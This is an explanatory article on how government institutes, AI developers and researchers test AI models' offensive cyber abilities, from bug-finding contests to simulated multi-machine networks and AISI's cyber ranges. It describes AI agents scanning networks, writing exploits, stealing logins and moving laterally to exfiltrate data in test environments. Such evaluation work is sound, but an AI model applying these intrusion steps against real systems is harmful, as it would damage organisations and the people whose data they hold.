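# Testing AI for cyberattack beyond bug-finding: what government institutes and safety evaluators added

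## What bug-finding tests measure and what they leave unasked

Offensive cyber evaluation tests what AI models could contribute to an attack on computer systems, whether the model acts alone or a person uses it. Much of the early work tested one skill, finding flaws in software. That skill is easy to score and useful to defenders, and by late 2026 AI models are very good at it. But finding a flaw is only one step in breaking into an organisation, and some intruders skip it. A high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model can do the other steps.

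A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can take advantage of. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by the Chrome browser's security team, distinguishes vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs by their consequences. An ordinary bug might freeze the screen, but an attacker can use a vulnerability to build an exploit, a working method of doing harm on someone else's computer, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. A patch is the software maker's fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker doesn't yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

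### From a flaw to a theft

A hypothetical dental-supply wholesaler has forty employees, a web shop, some office computers and a file server full of customer records. A contractor looks after the systems two days a week. An intruder starts by studying the company from outside to learn who works there and which software and version the shop runs on. The software's maker patched a serious flaw months ago, but the contractor never installed the update. The intruder gets an exploit for that flaw, packages it with a small remote-control program and sends the package to the shop's server, where it runs. This gives the intruder a foothold, meaning first access to a machine inside the target network.

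The foothold is of little use by itself, because the shop's server holds only product photos and prices. The intruder therefore sets the remote-control program to start whenever the server does, which is a simple case of persistence (keeping access to a system through restarts and attempts to clean it up). The intruder also sets up a channel for sending commands to the program, then searches the server and finds login details for a computer in the accounts department. That computer gives access to the file server. Moving from one compromised machine to others in this way is called lateral movement. On the fourth night, the intruder copies the customer records to a machine abroad.

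The contractor could have disrupted the intrusion by installing the update, keeping the shop's server apart from the office network, wiping and rebuilding that server on day three, or setting an alarm to go off when it first connected to the file server at three in the morning. The intruder used a flaw that somebody else had found and for which the maker had already published a fix.

Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts AI tests by a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The wholesaler's intruder went through all seven, and the lateral movement came between the last two.

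Testers rarely build a whole company for a model to attack. A cheaper option is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string. People have long competed at these, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 tasks from professional competitions into a standard test for AI. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack can run from start to finish, and it costs more to build than a CTF.

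### How bug-finding projects keep score

A bug-finding test is narrower than either. The model gets a program and has to show that it contains a bug, and sometimes has to fix the bug too.

Google's Project Naptime is an early example of the method. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, described it in June 2024. Naptime was a scaffold, software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model could browse the target's source code, run small scripts to prepare inputs, and watch the program in a debugger as it processed them. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked the claim, typically by seeing whether the program had crashed. Glazunov and Brand thought this kind of checking was the key to reliable results, because a crash is unambiguous and nobody has to judge a written account of a possible flaw.

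They tried Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta. Meta's testers had given each model a whole source file and asked for a single answer, with no room for reasoning and no tools. In that set-up, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the tests for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Inside Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 with one attempt per problem and 1.00 with ten. On a harder group of memory-corruption tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The model had not changed, so a low score can reflect the tester's set-up as much as the model. That problem affects every test of AI offense, including the more ambitious later ones.

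Crashes are also an imperfect measure. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the memory-corruption programs contained an easy crash that the test's designers had not intended. Without that shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The two researchers also cautioned that an isolated puzzle always contains a bug, which the player always reaches the same way, while much of real security research is working out where to look in a large system and what an attacker could control there.

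Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and moved from exercises to real software. Google Project Zero (2024) reported its first find, a memory flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite. The researchers gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a series of recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the changes might have left unfixed, which is easier than searching without a starting point. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October 2024, on the day they learned of it and before it appeared in an official release. The team then tried to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs, and failed after 150 hours of processor time. They called their results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well.

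The agent produced an input that crashed a test version of SQLite, along with an explanation of the cause. The human researchers judged that the same bug was probably exploitable in the version that users run. SQLite's developers needed no other information to fix it.

These results are from 2024, and Big Sleep has advanced considerably since. In July 2025 Google Cloud said that threat intelligence and Big Sleep had together identified another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about and were about to use. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* identified it as CVE-2025-6965, its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* later reported that the tool had found 20 flaws in open-source programs. By mid-2026, according to Google, it was checking all changes to Chrome's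 code every 24 hours.

The biggest public contest in bug-finding was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, so that they knew what there was to find. After the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) counted 22 planted flaws found and 15 patched, plus one real bug in SQLite. (That bug is what gave Google's researchers the idea of trying Big Sleep on SQLite.)

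In the final a year later, seven systems worked for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for using AI models. According to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Press reports from the time use an earlier total of 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws, and the average task cost about $152.

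*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of the contest, describes the scoring. A team earned one or two points for proving a flaw by submitting an input that made the program misbehave, for instance by crashing. A patch that removed the flaw and left the program working earned between three and six points. Correctly judging whether an automated warning was genuine earned up to one point. Combining all the findings about one flaw into a single report could add seven points if done correctly and subtract seven if done wrongly. Late submissions lost up to half their value. The organisers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, including 171.0 from patches and 79.6 from proofs.

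The ranking was only a rough guide even to bug-finding skill. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability, because several systems broke down partway through, probably from mundane problems such as a full disk.

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the newer contest's winning team, recounts that systems in the earlier one detected, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs. The newer contest did not score exploitation. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, and repairing the flaw earned more points.

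### Where bug-finding stands

By 2026 there was little doubt that AI could find flaws in real software. The vulnerability tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 new entries for the year by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, and the security company VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 the day before. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Microsoft used to publish about 100 security advisories a month. In October it published 1,415, according to a count by Cisco's security unit Talos in *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). Google reported that Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs across two releases, more than in the previous 23 releases combined.

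For defenders, the difficulty now comes after a bug is found, in judging whether it matters and fixing it. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security, and that the reports rarely come with a fix. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, note that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the flood of reports has peaked.

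By most counts, attacks have not grown as fast as published flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. The Next Web reported about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. But VulnCheck's figure, as relayed by KIberblick, is that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of flaws, which means that the number exploited doubles when the total does. All of these counts also miss attacks that nobody has noticed. They are still good evidence that a rise in newly found flaws does not bring an equal rise in break-ins, but they don't show how much a capable model could help an attacker who set out to exploit a flaw.

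### Five offense questions

The bug-finding projects reasonably stop scoring at a confirmed or patched flaw, because their purpose was defensive. Google Project Zero said that if developers fix a flaw before release, attackers never get the chance to use it. The Chrome team's account of a bug's life runs from finding it to sorting it, fixing it, shipping the update and getting users to restart their browsers. None of these steps requires knowing what an intruder would do after breaking in. Turning a confirmed flaw into a reliable exploit would take a developer's time and create a dangerous tool that defenders don't need.

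Most of an attacker's work comes after finding a bug, so a bug-finding score can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A model that finds many zero-days might get lost on its first unfamiliar network, while one that finds none might still be able to rob the dental wholesaler, since that intruder used a flaw that was already public. Assessing what an attacker could achieve with a model means asking five separate questions about offense.

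1. Can a model complete a whole attack chain? Mistakes add up over a long task. If an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right nine times in ten, with no second tries, it finishes only about 35% of the time. A model that notices its errors and recovers from them will do much better, and a test that ends after one step gives no information about whether it can.

2. Can it spread across many machines? The shop's server held nothing worth stealing. Reaching the file server meant keeping track of which machines existed, which logins opened which of them, and which were worth the trouble. A test built around a single program has no second machine to reach.

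3. Can it beat a hardened or watched network? A planted flaw guarantees a way in, and a careful company may offer none. There may also be an active defender, a person or system that watches the network during the attack and responds. In a bug-finding test a model can crash the target a thousand times at no cost. On a watched network the first crash might bring someone to look.

4. Can it keep its access? The theft at the wholesaler took four nights, and a restart on the second could have ended it. Bug-finding tests have no second night. The crash or the patch is the end of the run, so they cannot distinguish a model that could stay hidden for a month from one that would lose its foothold within the hour.

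5. Can it make an unskilled person dangerous? Testers call the quantity at stake uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Measuring it takes human volunteers, some with the model and some without, as in the study that Meta included in CyberSecEval 3 in 2024. A model's solo score is a poor substitute, because a beginner may not know what to ask for, or may fail to recognise a good answer.

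Three kinds of organization took up these questions. Government institutes test the leading models on the public's behalf. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Risk teams at AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own companies' models, partly to decide what safeguards a release needs. Outside evaluators build tests and run studies independently or under contract. One of them, Pattern Labs (later renamed Irregular), supplied the 50 unpublished tasks that Rodriguez and colleagues used.

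## Intrusion across many machines: the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic experiments

The dental wholesaler's intruder needed only one software flaw, and did the rest by searching machines and using the logins found there to reach others. Exploiting a single program is a narrow problem with quick feedback, because the attacker can soon see whether the program misbehaves. An attacker entering a network of thirty machines doesn't know at first how many there are. Each machine entered yields facts, such as a list of neighbours or a saved password, but most are useless. The attacker has to remember which login came from where, choose the next target, and notice when an approach has stopped working. Mistakes can also go unnoticed, because a scan with one wrong setting may come back empty, just as it would for a machine with no flaws.

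### Ten simulated networks

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines to test whether language models could carry out attacks across many machines on their own. Five of the researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University and one was at Anthropic. The largest network, with 50 machines, copies the layout, services and flaws of the one at Equifax, the credit bureau that suffered a huge data theft in 2017. The attacker's goal is to copy data out of 48 databases. A 45-machine network imitates that of the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and the goal is to reach 15 devices that control physical equipment. The other eight have simpler layouts. In a "chain", each of 25 machines holds the login for another. In a "dumbbell", 15 web servers each hold the login for a different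 database, so the attacker has to keep track of which server opens which database.

To measure partial progress, the researchers drew an attack graph for each network. Its points are states of the attack, such as having access to the web server, and its arrows are the actions that lead from one state to another. A full success is a path from a starting state through every goal state, and a partial success reaches at least one goal state. These graphs have between 125 and 246 states, whereas the puzzles in the original evaluation of PentestGPT, an earlier AI hacking assistant, had fewer than ten.

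In the first tests, three leading models of early 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each had a command line on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. Each model had five tries at each network, and none completed an attack. Only Sonnet 3.7 partly succeeded, taking 11 of the 25 files in one of the chain networks. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o with a person typing in its commands, reached no goal in three tries per network. Depending on the network, the models reached between 1% and 30% of the states in the graph.

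Singer and colleagues then examined the command logs for two of the networks. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant, meaning that they matched no step of a working attack. Of the relevant ones, between 6% and 41% contained errors. Small errors had large effects. For example, a model would run a scan with the wrong settings, miss the flaw, and abandon the machine instead of correcting the scan. "Irrelevant" is a slightly harsh label, since the people who wrote the reference attacks already knew the networks, and anyone exploring an unfamiliar network will try some things that fail. Still, a model that issues mostly irrelevant commands and covers so little of the graph is searching without clear direction.

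### What Incalmo took over

The researchers' remedy was Incalmo, a scaffold that sits between the model and the network and turns the model's high-level decisions into commands. The model chooses among five actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search it for information, or copy data out. Programs with no AI in them then carry out the action. One Incalmo service records everything discovered so far, and another uses that record to work out which routes to a target are open.

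In one run on the Equifax copy, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked Incalmo which machines it controlled, ordered a scan, and found two externally facing web servers. It had Incalmo move to one of them and search it, which turned up 48 logins. It used one login to enter a database and copy the data out, then did the same with the other 47. The attack took 54 minutes, including a pointless opening step in which the model tried to gain administrator rights it already had on its own machine.

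With Incalmo, models reached at least one goal in nine of the ten networks and every goal in five. Singer and colleagues tested nine models, giving each five tries per network and up to 75 minutes per try. They counted the best try, reasoning that a real attacker can start again until one attempt works. On the Equifax copy, four models went from 0.8% of the relevant states (about two out of 246) to more than 99%. The most expensive attack cost about $15. The models were much less consistent than these best-try results suggest. Only Claude Haiku 3.5, on the pipeline network, succeeded fully in all five tries. The next best was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which succeeded in four out of five on the Equifax copy.

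An experiment with parts of Incalmo removed suggests that the models had trouble working out what to do, as well as lacking the technical skill to do it. The researchers took away the five broad actions and left 19 smaller ready-made ones, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, along with the note-keeping services. The models did not have to write exploits or get the details of a command right, yet none of the nine reached a single goal in any network.

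Much of the difficulty therefore came from carrying out a long series of small steps. Mistakes add up over such a series, and Incalmo shortened it. Its notes mattered less. When the researchers hid the two services from the models but left the five actions in place, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks. When the researchers replaced all of Incalmo's programs with copies of Sonnet 3.5, success fell back to zero in the three networks where they tried it. Replacing only the program that moves between machines left partial success in all three.

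Even with all of Incalmo available, models still made some planning mistakes. They often reached one goal and stopped, although the route-finding service could have shown them more. In one run, Haiku 3.5 infected all 15 web servers in a dumbbell network twice before it touched a database, and lost 35 minutes doing so. In the one network where every model failed, the attacker had to break in and then scan again from inside, but even the best models went after other targets instead.

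The test conditions also limit what the nine-out-of-ten figure shows about real networks. The researchers had added all nine exploits in Incalmo's library by hand, and those were enough for these ten networks. In its June 2025 summary of the study, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the tooling was made with these scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need to add new tools to threaten real networks. The test networks also had no active defenders, no Windows machines and no zero-days.

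### The Equifax copy with standard tools

Singer and colleagues did not expect incremental model updates to fundamentally change the results for models working without Incalmo. This proved a poor forecast. By July 2025, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described Claude Opus 4 as markedly better at changing its approach when something failed, which was much of what the earlier models had been unable to do. Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months after Sonnet 3.7.

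For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, testers replaced Incalmo with a plain command line on a Kali machine and gave the models five tries at each of nine networks from the Carnegie Mellon work. They counted a try as successful if the model took at least one critical asset, which Singer and colleagues would have called partial success. Sonnet 4.5 made progress on four of the nine networks, including the dumbbell networks, where no earlier Claude model had succeeded under these conditions. No model obtained a critical asset on the other five. Anthropic interpreted those five failures as a critical gap in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks, but also concluded that specialised scaffolds become less necessary as models improve.

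A separate account from Anthropic describes the Equifax simulation stage by stage. Sonnet 3.5 without Incalmo never found the target. It searched the files on its own attacking machine, described its surroundings as "highly restricted" and stopped without scanning the network it was supposed to attack. Sonnet 4.5 scanned the target and within about two minutes identified the application running there. It wrote a working exploit for a serious published flaw in that application without looking anything up, found login keys on the web server, and went through that server to reach databases it could not contact directly.

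Sonnet 4.5 managed this in two of five tries. This shows that the model can do it, but not how often, because the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. It is also somewhat unclear how complete the theft was. The stage-by-stage account lists "2+" database files for Sonnet 4.5, compared with all 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo. But a January 2026 post by Anthropic, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, reports that Sonnet 4.5 took all of the simulated personal information.

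The simulation used the flaw behind the real Equifax breach, which people had been writing about for eight years by 2025. A model that recognises the flaw immediately is partly relying on memory. This is only a limited objection, because the real intruders also used a published flaw, which Equifax had left unpatched for months. But the simulation is a poor guide to how a model would perform on a network that nobody has written about.

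### Decoys and defenses: AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, released eight enterprise-like ranges in June 2026, with 156 internal machines in total. Only 43 of those machines lie on an intended attack route, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. A bad choice of target therefore wastes time, whereas in some of the Carnegie Mellon networks every machine had a way in, so the choice hardly mattered. Each range is also divided into three to seven networks, and the attacker can cross between them only through particular machines.

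The researchers tested six models, each inside a general-purpose coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. A run could last up to 500 steps or two hours. To prove that it had taken over a machine, the agent had to leave a marker file there, in a protected folder if the task called for administrator rights. In the basic condition the agent knew only the entry points. At the next level it also got a map of the network, and at the most generous level it got specific weaknesses and hints as well. Liu and colleagues report these success rates:

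| Model and agent | No hints, average of three runs | No hints, solved in any of three runs | Most detailed hints, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 22.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
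| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

The Opus 4.7 figures leave out 12 runs in which the model refused to attack on safety grounds. The models tested are all from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have followed.

In its best-documented run, GPT-5.5 broke into an entry machine, gained full control of it, and recovered an administrator's login from a database there. It then tunnelled into a second network, took over a machine in that one, and went on to a third. It stopped one step short of the end because it did not find the last set of credentials. Sonnet 3.5, working on its own on the copy of Equifax's network, had not found the first machine.

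The top agents took nearly everything in some ranges and never got past the entry point in others. Luck also played a large part in results on the same range. In one run, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a standard exploit toolkit and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit for the same service and got in. This kind of inconsistency explains the gap between the first two columns of the table. It matters to defenders because an attacker who can make three runs gets the higher number.

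The map hardly helped. GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 32.5% with it, and Opus 4.7's fell. Information about the specific weaknesses made a much larger difference to both. Liu and colleagues traced many of the failures to two habits. Agents spent long stretches on machines with no exploitable weakness, and they neglected to search the machines they had already taken. In one range, the route ran through a company wiki that held the login for a code repository. Agents broke into the wiki but did not search it properly.

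Some ranges had defenses. Antivirus software deleted suspicious files, and in selected ranges a simulated defender watched for signs such as repeated failed logins or noisy scanning. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain its foothold, so blocking known patterns was often not enough. But agents were bad at staying hidden. They repeatedly set off honeypots (fake services that exist to catch intruders) and left warnings in the logs. The researchers did not run the same ranges with the defenses switched off, so the scores don't show how much the defenses hindered the agents.

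### Scaffold or model

By mid-2026, a model could spread without human help through an unfamiliar network of about twenty machines with weaknesses and limited defenses, at least some of the time. How reliably models can do this is much less clear. Neither set of networks included Windows domains, which many offices use to manage logins centrally, so an ordinary company's network might be easier or harder to spread through than these.

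In early 2025, success depended mostly on the scaffold, Incalmo. Small, cheap models with Incalmo fully completed five networks, while larger models without it completed none. In the announcement carried by Business Wire, Singer attributed the result to "the right abstractions and guidance", and the experiments with parts of Incalmo removed support his explanation.

Most of the progress since then seems to come from the models rather than their scaffolds. Sonnet 4.5 did some of what Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo for with only a plain command line. Liu and colleagues also tested PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for this work, on the cases that all six of their agents had failed, and it failed them too, for much the same reasons. Three of the models in their table ran inside Claude Code. With detailed hints, Opus 4.7 scored about twice as high as the other two, and the scaffold can't explain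 that difference, although the excluded refusals might explain a little of it. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.5's lead comes from the model or the scaffold, since it ran only in Codex.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that on the institute's first two ranges, one of them a corporate network called The Last Ones, performance kept rising with no plateau as models got more computing effort per attempt. Some failures that seem to be caused by a weak model or a poor scaffold may therefore have happened because the run ended too early.

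Scaffolds still matter for judging risk. With Incalmo, the models of spring 2025 reached at least one goal in nine of ten networks, while Sonnet 4.5 without it managed four of nine. Attackers can build their own toolkits, so testing a model without one can understate what they could do with it, as Naptime had already shown for bug-finding.

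## The AI Security Institute's first two cyber ranges

AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. It relied at first on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), partly because developers often give the institute only a short time with a model before release, and CTFs are quick to mark. By early 2025 its staff wanted something closer to a real intrusion. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described how CTFs differ from one. Most run only on Linux servers. Their machines can usually all reach one another, so one scan reveals the whole layout. They contain few false trails and rarely include a monitoring system. They are also marked pass or fail, which doesn't show how far a failed attempt got.

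Ghanem wanted networks in which an agent would have to explore, back out of dead ends, and use what it learned in one place somewhere else. A document on one machine might reveal the layout of another part of the network. Software that generates ranges automatically is bad at creating these connections, so experts have to design each range as a whole. Few suitable ranges existed, and Ghanem thought this was because the people who could build them are mostly busy defending real networks.

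### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with a connection to the network but, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, no login details. It has to find flaws, steal logins, move between machines and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database. This also takes some reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

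*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as using the tools in Kali Linux plus some extra hacking tools. The agent's scaffold is a standard loop in which the model reasons, issues a command and reads the result. When the record of a run gets too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes. The model finds out when it has completed the whole task but gets no signal for completing part of it.

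The range's designers divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that the first milestone is initial reconnaissance and the ninth is full network takeover. A run's score is the number of steps the agent completes, so evaluators can distinguish an agent that got stuck at the first login from one that nearly reached the database.

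Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it went unsolved by AI models for longer than The Last Ones did. A step is a point in the attack that the designers chose to mark, and some steps take far more work than others. Step counts are therefore useful for comparing models on the same range, but not for comparing different ranges.

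### Results in April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its test results for the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

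Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the parts of the range made up of ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautioned against concluding that it was bad at such attacks.

AISI was still running CTFs alongside the ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's four levels of CTF task. The lowest is for technically minded people with little security knowledge, and the highest, expert, typically calls for ten or more years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

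OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it did so in 2 of 10 attempts and failed to complete Cooling Tower. It scored 71.4% on expert CTFs, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview (slightly lower than AISI's earlier figure for that model), 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI had reached about the same level as Anthropic within weeks, so the jump was not specific to Anthropic's training methods.

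AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The same post lists GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10 instead of 2.

With ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in 6 could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The difference between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview is therefore meaningless, and the second version's higher score on The Last Ones could be luck, though its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a developer can substantially change a model's capabilities without releasing a new model. Testing each model only once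 could miss such changes.

### Why a chain is harder than its steps

A small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large one over 32 steps. If a model has one try at each step, and success at one step has no bearing on the next, then getting each step right 95% of the time gives it about a 19% chance of completing the attack. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72.5%, almost four times as high. Someone who tested the 32 skills separately would see scores of 95% and 99% and might reasonably call the two models equally good.

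Real attacks usually allow second tries. If the 95% model detects each failure and gets one more equally good try, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of completing the attack rises from 19% to 92%. That gain is bigger than the one the 99% model gets from being better at every skill. Detecting the failure is the hard part. *CyScenarioBench*, from the testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well at individual tasks such as writing code but fail when they have to sequence them or fix their own errors.

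Real steps also affect one another. An agent that overlooks a login on the second machine may be unable to attempt the next five steps, and an agent that cannot do reverse engineering will fail at the same step in every run. The results on The Last Ones look more like this than like 32 equally hard steps. If every step had the same chance of success, *p*, and a run ended at the first failure, the average number of steps completed would be *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³². An average of 16 would require a *p* of about 95.3%, and a model with that *p* would complete the attack in about 21% of runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but completed the attack in none of its ten runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which would imply success in about 46% of runs, but it succeeded in 30%.

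Neither shortfall is large enough to prove much with ten runs, but both are in the direction one would expect if a few hard steps stop most runs. This matters for forecasting because a newer version of a model that learns to get past one of those steps may suddenly go from no completed attacks to several, even if its scores on separate skills have hardly changed.

### How much computing effort to allow

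AISI let each run on the ranges use up to 100 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and the count includes everything the model reads and writes. Much of the total comes from the agent having to reread its notes and earlier results each time it decides what to do next.

The token budget can determine whether a model passes or fails. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, as it did for some older models, it would have recorded no completed attacks and might have concluded that models could not yet complete them.

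The same effect appears in CTFs. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with much larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. The sums are still small for a determined attacker. The average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60.

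A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the ones that most resemble a real intrusion. AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

More tokens do not help every model. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the scores of five models on The Last Ones were still rising near the 100-million-token limit. They called a curve flat if, at its final rate of growth, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. The curve of the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had flattened at a low score, and the model had apparently reached its limit. The curve of the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview, had flattened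 at a high score. The three models in between (GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) were still improving when their runs ended, so their scores are minimum estimates of what they can do.

### The cyber time horizon

A score on a single range is a poor way to track progress over several years, because early models all score close to zero and later ones may all score close to full marks. AISI therefore also estimates a cyber time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. It assigns each of its CTFs the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate.

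AISI focuses on a success rate of 80% and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite. The 16 minutes refers to the expert's working time, not the model's, and the model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in that time.

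In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by almost three in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six. The newer estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI's researchers left out each in turn. Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of about 4.2 months from data by METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for programming. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which applies METR's method to five sets of security tasks, gives about five months.

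Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could no longer measure by how much. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the limit. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, researchers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and the suite had almost none left. The estimates for these two models therefore have very wide margins of error at the upper end.

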